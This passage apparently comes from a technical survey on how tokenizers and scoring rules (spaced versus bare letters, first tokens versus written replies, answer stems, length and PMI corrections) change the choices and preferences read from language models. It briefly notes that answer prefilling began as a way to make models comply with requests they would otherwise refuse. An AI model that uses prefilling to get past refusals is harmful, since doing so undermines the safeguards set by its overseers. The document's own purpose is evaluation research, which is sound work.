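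We can learn little about capable models from the letter results, because all 49 models were at chance on letters. A model that can't connect a letter with its option spreads its guesses in much the same way whatever its tokenizer, so the decision term stays near 2 bits, the value for guessing among four options. On MMLU, this term made up 83% of the code length in the TokSuite models and 75% in the TokEval models, but it hardly varied between tokenizers. A tokenizer could change the choices of a model that does connect letters with options, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that would happen.

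The answer-text results are more informative. Across the 24 TokEval tokenizers, ARC-Easy accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the decision term but only −0.37 with total code length. The tokenizers considerably changed the probability of the correct answers, but much of that change was only weakly related to which option the model picked.

HellaSwag is a partial exception because it is the only benchmark where the confidence intervals for the answer-text slopes extend above 0.5. People wrote its correct endings, while an older language model wrote the wrong ones. Models with a lower code length on human writing therefore gain more on the correct endings than on the wrong ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo checked this by removing the passage and scoring the endings alone. The TokEval models still picked the correct ending 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 36% with the passage.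 The decision term kept about 95% of its slope. The same problem could arise in a preference study if one option is in everyday language and the other in technical or bureaucratic language. A tokenizer that suits one style could then favour the option written in that style, whatever the question.

The results also depended on how the evaluator separated the prompt from the answer. With TokenMonster and BLOOM, adding an answer can change the prompt's tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo gave the models the tokens of the complete string, as the TokSuite evaluation does. The standard rule in a widely used evaluation program keeps the prompt's original tokens instead. Under that rule, the TokSuite slope for MMLU answer texts falls from 0.33 to 0.19. The change comes entirely from TokenMonster and BLOOM, two of the 14 tokenizers.

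These slopes describe totals over a whole benchmark. A new tokenizer can make the correct option more likely on one question and less likely on another, and the two changes can cancel in the total even if both choices reverse. A tokenizer can therefore change many individual choices even when the slope is low.

### Tokenizers built for one language

Differences might be larger when a tokenizer suits a language poorly. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models that used Llama's tokenizer with models that used one built for their own language. Llama's tokenizer averages 4.9 characters per token in English but 3.6 to 3.8 in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The new tokenizers average 5.0 to 5.1. The table gives each model's accuracy in its own language, first with Llama's tokenizer and then with the new one.

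| Language | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 52.7% → 56.6% | 53.3% → 55.8% |
| French | 48.0% → 50.4% | 50.6% → 51.2% |
| Portuguese | 51.6% → 53.5% | 50.0% → 56.8% |
| English | 57.7% → 58.9% | 67.6% → 66.8% |

The English rows are a useful comparison because the new English tokenizer is hardly more efficient than Llama's. English scores moved by about one point, up on one benchmark and down on the other. The Spanish gains of 3.9 and 2.5 points and the Portuguese gain of 6.8 points on ARC-Easy are larger.

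Janeiro and colleagues attribute much of the gap between languages to how scores are calculated. They argue that splitting Spanish words into more pieces lowers the summed scores of Spanish answers regardless of what the model knows. This explains why Spanish text gets a low probability in general, but it explains wrong choices less convincingly. All the options in a Spanish question are in Spanish, so the reduction should mostly cancel out when the options are compared, unless the tokenizer splits some of them much more finely than others.

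The models also trained on different amounts of text. Each trained on 60 billion tokens, which at 5.1 characters per token is over a third more Spanish text than at 3.8. Janeiro and colleagues point out that an inefficient tokenizer reduces the amount of text a model trains on. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect better training as well as better measurement, and the comparison can't separate the two. Two tests where the Spanish models had to write their answers don't help separate them, because scores stayed below 5% with either tokenizer.

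### From right answers to preferences

The difference in average accuracy between two models can understate how many choices the tokenizer changes. If one model scores 60% and another 64%, they must differ on at least 4% of the questions, but they may differ on many more if each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. In a preference study that reports individual choices, each of these reversals would count as a difference between the models.

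As with unequal scored shares, close preferences are the easiest to reverse. The TokSuite questions were easy by design, and a shift of 1 nat can't reverse a preference of 90 to 10, though it could reverse any preference weaker than about 73 to 27.

None of these experiments measured preferences or values, and none changed the tokenizer of a frontier model. The tokenizer comparisons used base models with at most a few billion parameters. Base models haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which may also change how it weighs options. Altıntaş and colleagues list larger models and instruction-following models as future work.

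A direct test would be to take two models that differ only in their tokenizers, give them the same instruction training, and ask them the same preference questions. The released TokSuite models are a possible starting point, but they can't yet match letters to options, so researchers would have to either score the answer texts or train pairs of larger models that can use the letters.

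## Experiments that read one model's answer in several ways

Anyone with an open-weight model can ask it one question and score the answer in two ways, which takes less compute than training models that differ only in their tokenizers. The model stays the same, so any difference in its apparent choice comes from how the answer is read. Some of these experiments change only a token. Others also change the prompt or let the model write a full reply, which introduces causes unrelated to tokenization.

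### The letter with and without its space

*Mind the Gap* reports the fullest test of whether to read "D" or "_D" after "Answer:", covering 15 models from GPT Neo 2.7B to Qwen 2.5 72B. The main test used MMLU's 14,042 questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. Reading the letter with its space gave higher accuracy on all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 13 models, all except Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, under McNemar's test, which takes the questions that only one reading gets right and checks whether they favour one reading by more than chance would explain.

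The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bands by the renormalised probability of the chosen letter. For each band, they calculated the gap between the average probability and the percentage of correct answers. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band, to get the calibration error. This error fell for 12 of the 15 models, significantly for ten of them. The table shows eight of the models, ordered by how much accuracy they gained.

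| Model | Accuracy, "A" | Accuracy, "_A" | Calibration error, "A" | Calibration error, "_A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.28 | 77.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
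| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |

Which model ranked first depended on whether the answer was read from "A" or from "_A", the letter with a leading space. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.38 points with "A" but behind it by 0.64 points with "_A". Only one other pair of models changed places. Switching from "A" to "_A" raised the scores of the three Qwen models by 1.3 to 1.8 points and those of the three Mistral models by 0.1 to 0.4, so reading the bare letter puts Qwen at a disadvantage.

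Average accuracy also rose on five other datasets (two sets of school science questions, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA). Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest gain, 11.7 points, rising from 63.3% to 75.0%. The text of *Mind the Gap* reports this gain for HellaSwag, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA.

The researchers then varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy gain from reading the letter with a leading space was 1.9 points with five solved examples, 2.1 with labels in brackets, and between 2.3 and 4.3 in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese. Over five random orders of the options, the gain stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Changing the order while reading the answer the same way moved accuracy by only about one point.

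Numeric labels work as a control, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer never joins a space to a digit. Accuracy was 62.21% and calibration error was 1.94 either way. This shows that the effect depends on whether the tokenizer can join the space to the label, not on the space character itself.

The researchers also tested the main argument for the bare letter, that it matches the token in the list of options. They put a space before each letter in the list, so that the list contained "_A". If matching the list mattered much, the lead of "_A" should have grown, but it shrank from 2.5 to 1.4 points. The prompt boundary problem is probably a better explanation for the lead, since the model would rarely have seen a space token followed by a separate letter.

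When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, accuracy was 69.64% with "A" and 70.11% with "_A", and the difference was no longer significant. By the time the model answers, its reasoning has usually arrived at an option, so one letter is much more probable than the others and a small error can't reverse the choice. Calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75 with "_A", so the label's form affected the model's measured confidence even when it had little effect on the choice.

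### Reading a letter that has almost no probability

Guo and colleagues compared the two forms at the same scored position, so the prompt didn't change. A Qwen3 model read a short note and answered a multiple-choice question about a passage. In 120 cases the note contained the answer, and in the other 120 it was about an unrelated passage.

| | Letters with a space | Letters without a space |
|---|---|---|
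| Median option mass, answer in note | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.000 |
| Median option mass, unrelated note | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.000 |
| Accuracy, answer in note | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy, unrelated note | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy overall | 69.58% | 72.08% |

The letters with a space had almost no probability and were never the most likely token, yet they gave the same choice as the bare letters in 231 of the 240 cases (96.25%). The choices mostly agreed because the version with a space held a similar share of each letter's probability. If that share is 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ for A and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for B, scoring the letters with a space reverses a preference for A only if it is weaker than 2 to 1. The bare letters gave six more right answers, five of them in the cases with unrelated notes. The model had little relevant information in those cases, so its preferences were probably weak.

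In *Mind the Gap*, the better reading was the letter with a space, and in this test it was the letter without one. In both cases, it was the token that the tokenizer would produce right after the prompt. After "Answer:", most tokenizers produce "_A", while Qwen3's chat template ends with a line break, after which the usual token is "A". Always reading "_A" would therefore fail on many chat models, but continuation encoding gives the right token if the evaluator writes the answer as it would appear there, with or without a space.

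In both experiments, the wrong form also changed a minority of choices. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.46 points on MMLU, a net 345 of 14,042 questions, so at least 345 of its choices changed.

### Why higher accuracy doesn't settle the matter

These gains in accuracy don't by themselves show that one form measures preferences better. Accuracy is agreement with an answer key, which preference questions don't have. A reading can even score higher because it differs from what the model would do.

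In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject when it could write its own replies. A first-token reading still assigns an answer to every question and gets some of them right. It therefore gives a higher score than the written replies, but wrongly implies that the model would answer these questions.

A correction can raise accuracy in a similar way. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, wrote questions in which every wrong option was better known than the right one, measured by Wikipedia page views. Correcting the models' probabilities to give popular options less weight raised average accuracy across 22 models from 43.8% to 75.8%. When the right option was the best known, the same correction added only 2.5 points. Most of the gain therefore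 came from the choice of wrong options. In a preference study, this correction could hide a real preference for familiar things.

An evaluator who wants to predict what a model will write can check the reading against written replies. Guo and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models, using 240 passages and the models' own notes. The bare letter matched the written answer in all 719 replies that named a letter. The letter with a space gave a different choice from the bare letter in 8, 9 and 4 cases on the three models. This agreement with written replies supports the bare letter more strongly than the rise in accuracy does. *Mind the Gap* compares its two readings with the answer key rather than written replies, so it doesn't show which reading better predicts what those 15 models write.

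### First tokens and written replies

In earlier models, different ways of reading the same answer agreed much less often. *My Answer is C* tested six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 opinion-survey questions, each asked with its options in ten different orders. A classifier trained to identify the choice in each written reply was right on 99% of test replies.

The first token and the written reply gave different answers in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, the rate of disagreement ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% when graded by its first token and 41.0% when graded by its written reply, while Mixtral's two scores differed by 0.4 points.

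Llama 2's replies always began with a space token, so the first token could never be a letter. Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer:" before its letter. Wang and colleagues therefore also read Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. The choices read from these tokens were slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but still less stable than the written replies. This suggests that reading one or two tokens too early explains only a small part of the difference.

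Refusals explain more of the disagreement between first tokens and written replies. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions in *My Answer is C*, but reading only the first token usually counts a refusal as a choice. Disagreement was also common on questions the models did answer, and one cause was copying from the prompt. Llama 2 70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time when the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", compared with 32% when they just asked the model to start with a letter. The written replies were spread more evenly over the options. Choosing between the tokens "C" and "_C" would not remove this effect, because the example makes the letter itself more likely.

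Reading the wrong form of the letter changed up to 4% of choices in the tests by Guo and colleagues, while first tokens and replies disagreed on as many as half of the MMLU questions. The models differ, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for the leading space to be the main cause of the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues recommend using the written reply because it is more robust. They shuffled the options several times and measured the entropy of the choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same option and higher if its choices vary.

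| Model | Disagreement on MMLU | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Replies are more stable than first tokens when the two often disagree, and equally stable when they mostly agree, as in Mistral 7B. On Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the replies favoured particular letters less than the first tokens did, even after the researchers corrected the first tokens for label bias with the method of Zheng and colleagues.

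However, some of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B showed no label bias on the moral scenarios because it answered none of them. In a preference study, consistent refusal is a finding about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which option the model favours.

### Answer stems

An evaluator can make the first token more likely to be an answer by writing the beginning of the model's reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tests this on eight instruction-trained models and 14 benchmarks. By default, the reply begins "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", followed by a space. The table shows results on MMLU. The middle columns give the percentage of questions on which the most likely token in the whole vocabulary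 was an option's letter.

| Model | Letter most likely, no stem | Letter most likely, with stem | Accuracy, no stem | Accuracy, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

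Without a stem, Gemma 2 9B always began its reply with "The", and the letters had small probabilities. Picking the most probable letter gave an accuracy of only 33.9%. Phi-4 also rarely began with a letter, but the same method gave 76.4%. So when the letters have little probability, the option mass alone doesn't show whether the most probable letter is likely to be correct.

The stem raised every model's average accuracy across the 14 benchmarks, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. An instruction to reply only with one of the options was less reliable. On a set of easy science questions, the instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the stem raised it to 94.7%.

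The stem doesn't remove the choice between "A" and "_A". All ten stems in the study end with a colon and a space. The results of *Mind the Gap* imply that a stem should end before the space when a letter follows, because many tokenizers would join the space to the letter. The trailing space may be one reason Mistral-Nemo and Phi-4 still often began with something else, but the study doesn't test stems without it. Before a number, a trailing space is usually right, since most recent tokenizers keep spaces and digits apart.

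Guo and colleagues used a stem of this second kind, "Out of 100 such readers, about" followed by a space. They gave models a note and a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Without the stem, the Qwen3 models usually answered the multiple-choice question first, so the first token was a letter and the numbers had almost no probability. The stem raised the median option mass above one half on all nine models tested.

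The forecasts also became more informative. Across three Qwen3 models, the average AUC rose from 0.493 to 0.615. The AUC is the probability that a forecast is higher for a question the reader gets right than for one the reader gets wrong, and guessing gives 0.5. Renormalisation alone can't explain the increase, because the researchers renormalised the forecasts both with and without the stem.

High option mass does not guarantee the best reading, and neither does using the model's written reply. When the researchers deleted the quoted question's instruction to answer with a letter, the median option mass for the numbers without a stem rose above 0.9998 on the Qwen3 models. But the average AUC over four models was 0.049 lower than with the stem. Taking the forecast from the model's written reply gave an AUC 0.077 lower than with the stem, because the written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B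 wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Probabilities can show differences in strength between passages even when the model writes the same top choice for each.

A stem also changes what the evaluator is measuring, because it makes the model answer at once, without reasoning, and makes refusal harder. The technique began as a way to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. An evaluator can use a stem to find out which option a model favours if it has to choose, but not to predict how often it would choose at all. The 2025 study found that accuracy with a stem was often close to the accuracy of free replies, except on some mathematics and science questions that need more reasoning. However, it compared only total scores, which can be equal even when the model's choices differ.

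The wording of the stem can also affect the model's choice, especially on moral questions. Across the ten stems, the standard deviation of accuracy on MMLU was below one point for every model. On Moral Stories, a benchmark of moral decisions, the standard deviation ranged from about 3 to 9 points. The default stem reduced Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories from 77.5% to 64.3%, although it raised the model's average over all the benchmarks by 14.9 points. Preference questions are probably closer to Moral Stories than to MMLU, so an evaluator who uses a stem should try several.

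### When the scoring method changes more than the token

Evaluators also choose between label scoring, answer-text scoring and other methods, which differ in much more than tokenization. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, humour, metaphor and other kinds of indirect language. They had four models write free answers, scored the options' words, scored the labels, asked for a rating of each option from 1 to 5, and measured how similar the model's internal representations of the question and each option were.

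Label scoring gave the best results on three of the four models, but on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers did best and even answer-text scoring beat label scoring. The choice of method also seemed to matter more for the weaker models. Using the same method for every model may therefore favour the models it suits.

Tokenization could have contributed to these differences, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the methods, such as whether the prompt lists the options. Tsvilodub and colleagues list other types of tokenizer as future work.

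Abdallah and colleagues based their main results on the probabilities of the letters A to D, and checked four models again by scoring full sequences. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.6 points lower with full sequences, but what they call popularity bias remained. They measure this bias as the correlation between how popular the chosen option is and whether it is correct. When all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, Llama 3 8B's correlation was −0.87 with letter probabilities and −0.85 with full sequences.

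This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right choice in these questions is always the least popular option. Even random choices would give a strongly negative correlation, whatever the scoring method. The version with randomly selected wrong options is a better test, although right answers also tend to be less popular there. In that version, the two scoring methods gave correlations of −0.21 and −0.23 for Llama 3 8B, and similarly close values for the other three models. The association therefore doesn't depend on reading a single token, but neither scoring method shows how much of it comes from a preference for popular options.

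The same study also compares letter choices with free answers. Five models first answered questions without seeing any options. Each model was then given the questions it had answered correctly, with the right answer listed among better-known wrong ones. The models chose the right letter only 52% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues attribute this to the pull of famous names. But across all 22 models, average accuracy was about the same with famous wrong options as with random ones (43.8% and 42.5%), so some models may have had trouble matching letters to options. Repeating the test on the same questions with random wrong options would help distinguish these explanations.

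## Tests of length, baseline and other score corrections

Longer or rarer answers tend to get lower probabilities regardless of the question, so evaluators who score the options' own words usually correct the probabilities before comparing them. The table lists the common scoring rules, where x is the prompt, o is an option and u is a short neutral prompt such as "Answer:".

| Rule | Score of option o |
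|---|---|
| No correction | log P(o given x) |
| Length normalisation | log P(o given x) ÷ length of o in tokens, characters or bytes |
| PMI correction | log P(o given x) − log P(o given u) |
| Contextual calibration | P(o given x) ÷ P(o given x with the input blanked out) |
| Summing forms | Sum of P(f given x) over the listed surface forms f of o |

Researchers have mostly judged these corrections by accuracy, but in a preference study a correction should remove the effects of an option's wording and keep the effects of the model's preferences.

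### No correction

The uncorrected score is the probability of one exact string, so it is valid for predicting which of two strings a model is more likely to write. For other purposes, it is biased towards short and common wordings.

Schaeffer and Koyejo isolate the effect of length with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. Each extra token therefore lowers an option's log-probability by ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. The option with the fewest tokens always gets the highest uncorrected score, so a model that has learned nothing seems to prefer it overwhelmingly.

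This bias doesn't show up in benchmark accuracy, because the option with the fewest tokens is correct about as often as any other. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models stayed near chance at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. In a preference study, the same bias would look like a consistent preference for options that the tokenizer keeps as a single token. The bias is much weaker in trained models, because the later tokens of a word are often nearly certain once the first has appeared.

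### Division by tokens

Length normalisation replaces an option's total log-probability with an average. It assumes that log-probability falls with length at the same rate for every option. Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on how the tokenizer splits each option.

Suppose two models choose between the tasks "gardening" and "bookkeeping". Both give "_gardening" a log-probability of −4.0 and "_bookkeeping" −5.4, so both are about four times as likely to write "gardening" as "bookkeeping". Tokenizer 1 splits each word into two tokens. Tokenizer 2 splits "gardening" into two tokens and "bookkeeping" into three ("_book", "keep" and "ing"). With the leading space, the words are 10 and 12 bytes long.

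| | Tokenizer 1, gardening | Tokenizer 1, bookkeeping | Tokenizer 2, gardening | Tokenizer 2, bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total log-probability | −4.0 | −5.4 | −4.0 | −5.4 |
| Average per token | −2.00 | −2.70 | −2.00 | −1.80 |
| Average per byte | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.45 |

Under per-token scoring, "gardening" ranks higher in the first model and "bookkeeping" ranks higher in the second, although each word has the same total probability in both models. The extra split raises the score of "bookkeeping" because the same total log-probability is averaged over three tokens. The per-byte scores don't change, because the number of bytes depends only on the text.

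In practice, a finer split may also lower a word's probability, as Lesci and colleagues found for words just outside the vocabulary. If the extra split lowered the log-probability of "bookkeeping" by more than 0.6, per-token scoring would pick "gardening" with both tokenizers. The two effects work in opposite directions, but an evaluator can't assume they will cancel.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a case in which the split decided the choice. The study tested whether models choose the singular or plural form of a verb to match its subject. When the singular form had two tokens and the plural form had one, the singular always had the higher per-token average after the early stages of training, even when the subject was plural. The study concludes that averaging per token corrects too strongly for length. For example, if the first token of a two-token verb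 has a probability of 0.01 and the second, which merely completes the word, has 0.95, the average log-probability is −2.33, the same as for a one-token verb with a probability of 0.097. A one-token verb with a probability of 0.05 would score lower than the two-token verb, although the model is about five times as likely to write it.

Dividing by token count gives every option the same score in an untrained model, −ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. This is an argument for the correction, because a model that has learned nothing should not favor any option. But in a trained model, some tokens are much easier to predict than others, so equal scores before training don't guarantee a fair comparison.

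Researchers still use the per-token average. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure a model's "relative preference" for an answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) scored short option names such as "escalate" and "hold" on two Qwen 2.5 models, once by the per-token average and once by the first token that differed. The two methods' accuracy agreed within the margin of error in every condition, so the choice between them may matter little for short labels. *SimCT* (2026) found a small advantage for token division when training Gemma 2 on the probabilities of Qwen 2.5, with an average benchmark score of 32.8, compared with 32.2 for byte division and 32.0 for no correction. Those benchmarks measure how well Gemma 2 learned, not whether token division identifies the option a model prefers.

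Per-token scores are not valid for comparing preferences between models with different tokenizers. Within one model, they are safe only if the options have the same number of tokens, in which case dividing by that number does not change their order.

### Division by characters or bytes

In English, most characters take one byte, so dividing by characters or by bytes gives nearly the same result. In other scripts, the two methods can rank options differently. A Khmer character, for example, typically takes three bytes (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026). Suppose a Khmer option has 10 characters, 30 bytes and a log-probability of −15, while an English option has 10 characters, 10 bytes and a log-probability of −8. The English option scores higher per character (−0.8 against −1.5), but the Khmer option scores higher per byte (−0.5 against −0.8). Preference questions rarely mix scripts, but an evaluator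 who compares scores across languages has to choose a unit.

Both units keep the divisor the same for every tokenizer, but the log-probability can still change. If a third tokenizer split "gardening" more finely and this reduced its log-probability to −5.0, its per-byte score would fall to −0.50 and "bookkeeping" would win at −0.45. The uncorrected score would still favour "gardening". Dividing by bytes would reverse the choice because it raises the longer word's score more.

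The divided scores also no longer measure the strength of a preference. In the first example, the model is four times as likely to write "gardening" as "bookkeeping", so gardening's share is 80%. Exponentiating and renormalising the per-byte scores gives 51%. This percentage depends on the length of the words, so an evaluator can't compare it with the percentage for another pair of options, or use it to calculate the log-odds that a model of utility needs.

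### Why no score is neutral between tokenizers

The claim that bytes solve the tokenizer problem is common in research on language models. Meister writes that dividing a model's loss by bytes makes it comparable across tokenizers, whatever their vocabularies. This is correct in the sense that every model gets the same divisor for the same text. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it is wrong in another sense, again using untrained models. For such a model, the number of bits per byte is

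bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

A model that has learned nothing can still score far better in bits per byte with one tokenizer than with another, because a tokenizer built from ordinary text already makes common strings more probable. A larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens per byte but requires more bits for each token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, such a model scores 8 bits per byte with a vocabulary of only the 256 single bytes, 3.24 with about 24,000 tokens, and 3.93 with about a million. The vocabulary size that gives the lowest figure is 504 tokens for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

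The same effect can determine which option a model picks. An untrained model scored per byte picks the option with the fewest tokens per byte. That option is "bookkeeping" with tokenizer 1, which splits its 12 bytes into two tokens, and "gardening" with tokenizer 2.

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that no score can have all three of the following properties. They call this the tokenizer trilemma.

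- Only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers split it.
- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizers.

The proof starts with two tokenizers whose untrained models, A and B, give texts different probabilities. Suppose the real text follows A exactly. Someone could then use A's tokenizer to build a model that copies B's predictions. The first property implies that A scores better than this copy, because A matches the real text. The second property implies that the copy scores the same as B. A therefore scores better than B, which contradicts the third property.

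Per-byte scores have the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score restores the third but loses the second. The unigram-normalised loss, which divides each token's probability by that token's frequency, has a similar trade-off. Earlier researchers had called this loss insensitive to vocabulary and reported that its correlation with bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte, was 0.989. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from comparing models of different sizes. When they removed the differences between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057.

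A claim that a score is tokenizer-neutral is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these properties the score has. For measuring preferences, the useful property is a version of the second. Two models that give each answer the same total probability, summed over all its surface forms, should get the same result. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score with this property can't also reward a model for predicting the exact wording. That loss is acceptable in a study of dispositions. Per-byte scores do reward predicting the exact wording, so they lack this property.

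### PMI correction

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because". They took the neutral prompt from the same domain as the question because the models' estimates of an answer's probability varied widely when there was no context.

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the bathing question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0005. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as probable and "puddle" 8 times as probable, so the correction changes the choice from "puddle" to "whirlpool bath".

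In terms of an option's total probability T and scored share s, the correction computes

[T(x) × s(x)] ÷ [T(u) × s(u)]

The share cancels if it is the same after the question and after the neutral prompt. Any constant penalty for an awkward split also cancels, which makes the correction attractive for comparing tokenizers. But the correction also adjusts for T(u), the total probability that the model gives the option before it sees the question.

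The table shows GPT-3 175B's accuracy in the original tests. The "baseline only" column comes from choosing the option with the highest probability after the neutral prompt, without the question.

| Dataset | Chance | Baseline only | No correction | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
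| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI correction gave the best or joint best result on 10 of 16 datasets for this model. The baseline column partly explains where it helped. On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest baseline was right only 10.6% of the time, far below chance. The right answers were usually the less likely strings, so dividing by the baseline helped. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, right answers tended to have higher baselines, so dividing by the baseline discarded useful information. Holtzman and colleagues note that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often strange in themselves, and that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases. COPA is an exception, because the correction helped even though the baseline was slightly better than chance. The gains therefore depend partly on how a dataset's writers chose its wrong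 options, which preference questions don't have.

Length normalisation may work for a related reason. Holtzman and colleagues point out that BPE tends to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer is a rough measure of how rare it is. Dividing an answer's score by its length would then be a crude form of baseline correction.

### A control without competing forms

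On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, Holtzman and colleagues were able to remove surface-form competition altogether by putting each option in the prompt and scoring the same continuation. The options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", which would normally be scored after "The bar closed because", became the prompts "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the scored text was "the bar closed". The phrasings "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had differed by about 4 in log-probability when scored as answers, but as prompts both gave the continuation a log-probability of about −12.

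Uncorrected, per-token and PMI scores gave the same accuracy on the flipped questions because the scored string is the same for every option. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason uncorrected and per-token scores did worse than PMI on the original questions. The result for GPT-3 175B supports this only weakly, because removing the competition did not by itself raise accuracy. The model scored 83.6% on the flipped questions, compared with 85.2% for uncorrected scores on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original questions have more natural wording, which could have hidden a gain.

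Preference studies can use the same design. An evaluator can ask separately whether the model would like to do the gardening and whether it would like to do the bookkeeping, then compare the two probabilities of "yes". The scored word is the same both times, so its spelling and frequency are constant. However, a model may say "yes" to both with near certainty, and accepting an option is different from choosing it over another.

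### Listing the options instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether evaluators still need PMI correction when the prompt lists the options. They tested six models, three trained only to predict text and three with further training, on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The table shows four of the models' accuracy on MMLU with no solved examples in the prompt, before and after PMI correction.

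| Model | Question only | Options listed, text scored | Options under letters, letters scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.0 → 35.2 | 31.5 → 27.7 | 26.2 → 28.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 37.8 → 41.3 | 34.7 → 30.5 | 36.5 → 27.5 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 34.0 → 39.0 | 51.8 → 39.1 | 53.9 → 37.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.9 → 50.7 | 60.6 → 52.5 | 63.8 → 54.0 |

The correction helped every model when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also showed the options, which greatly helped Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003, the correction lowered those two models' accuracy by 8 to 17 points. There were exceptions on other datasets. On OpenBookQA, for example, the correction raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.4% with letters.

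Listing the options makes the correction less necessary, because the model can see which wording to use. For text-davinci-003, listing the options with letters raised the average option mass from 1.2% to 99.8%. For GPT-3 davinci, adding one solved example to the lettered prompt raised it to 98.7%. But a model with a high option mass may still be unable to use the list. OPT 30B was less accurate with lettered options, when its option mass was 81%, than with the question alone, when it was 0.7%.

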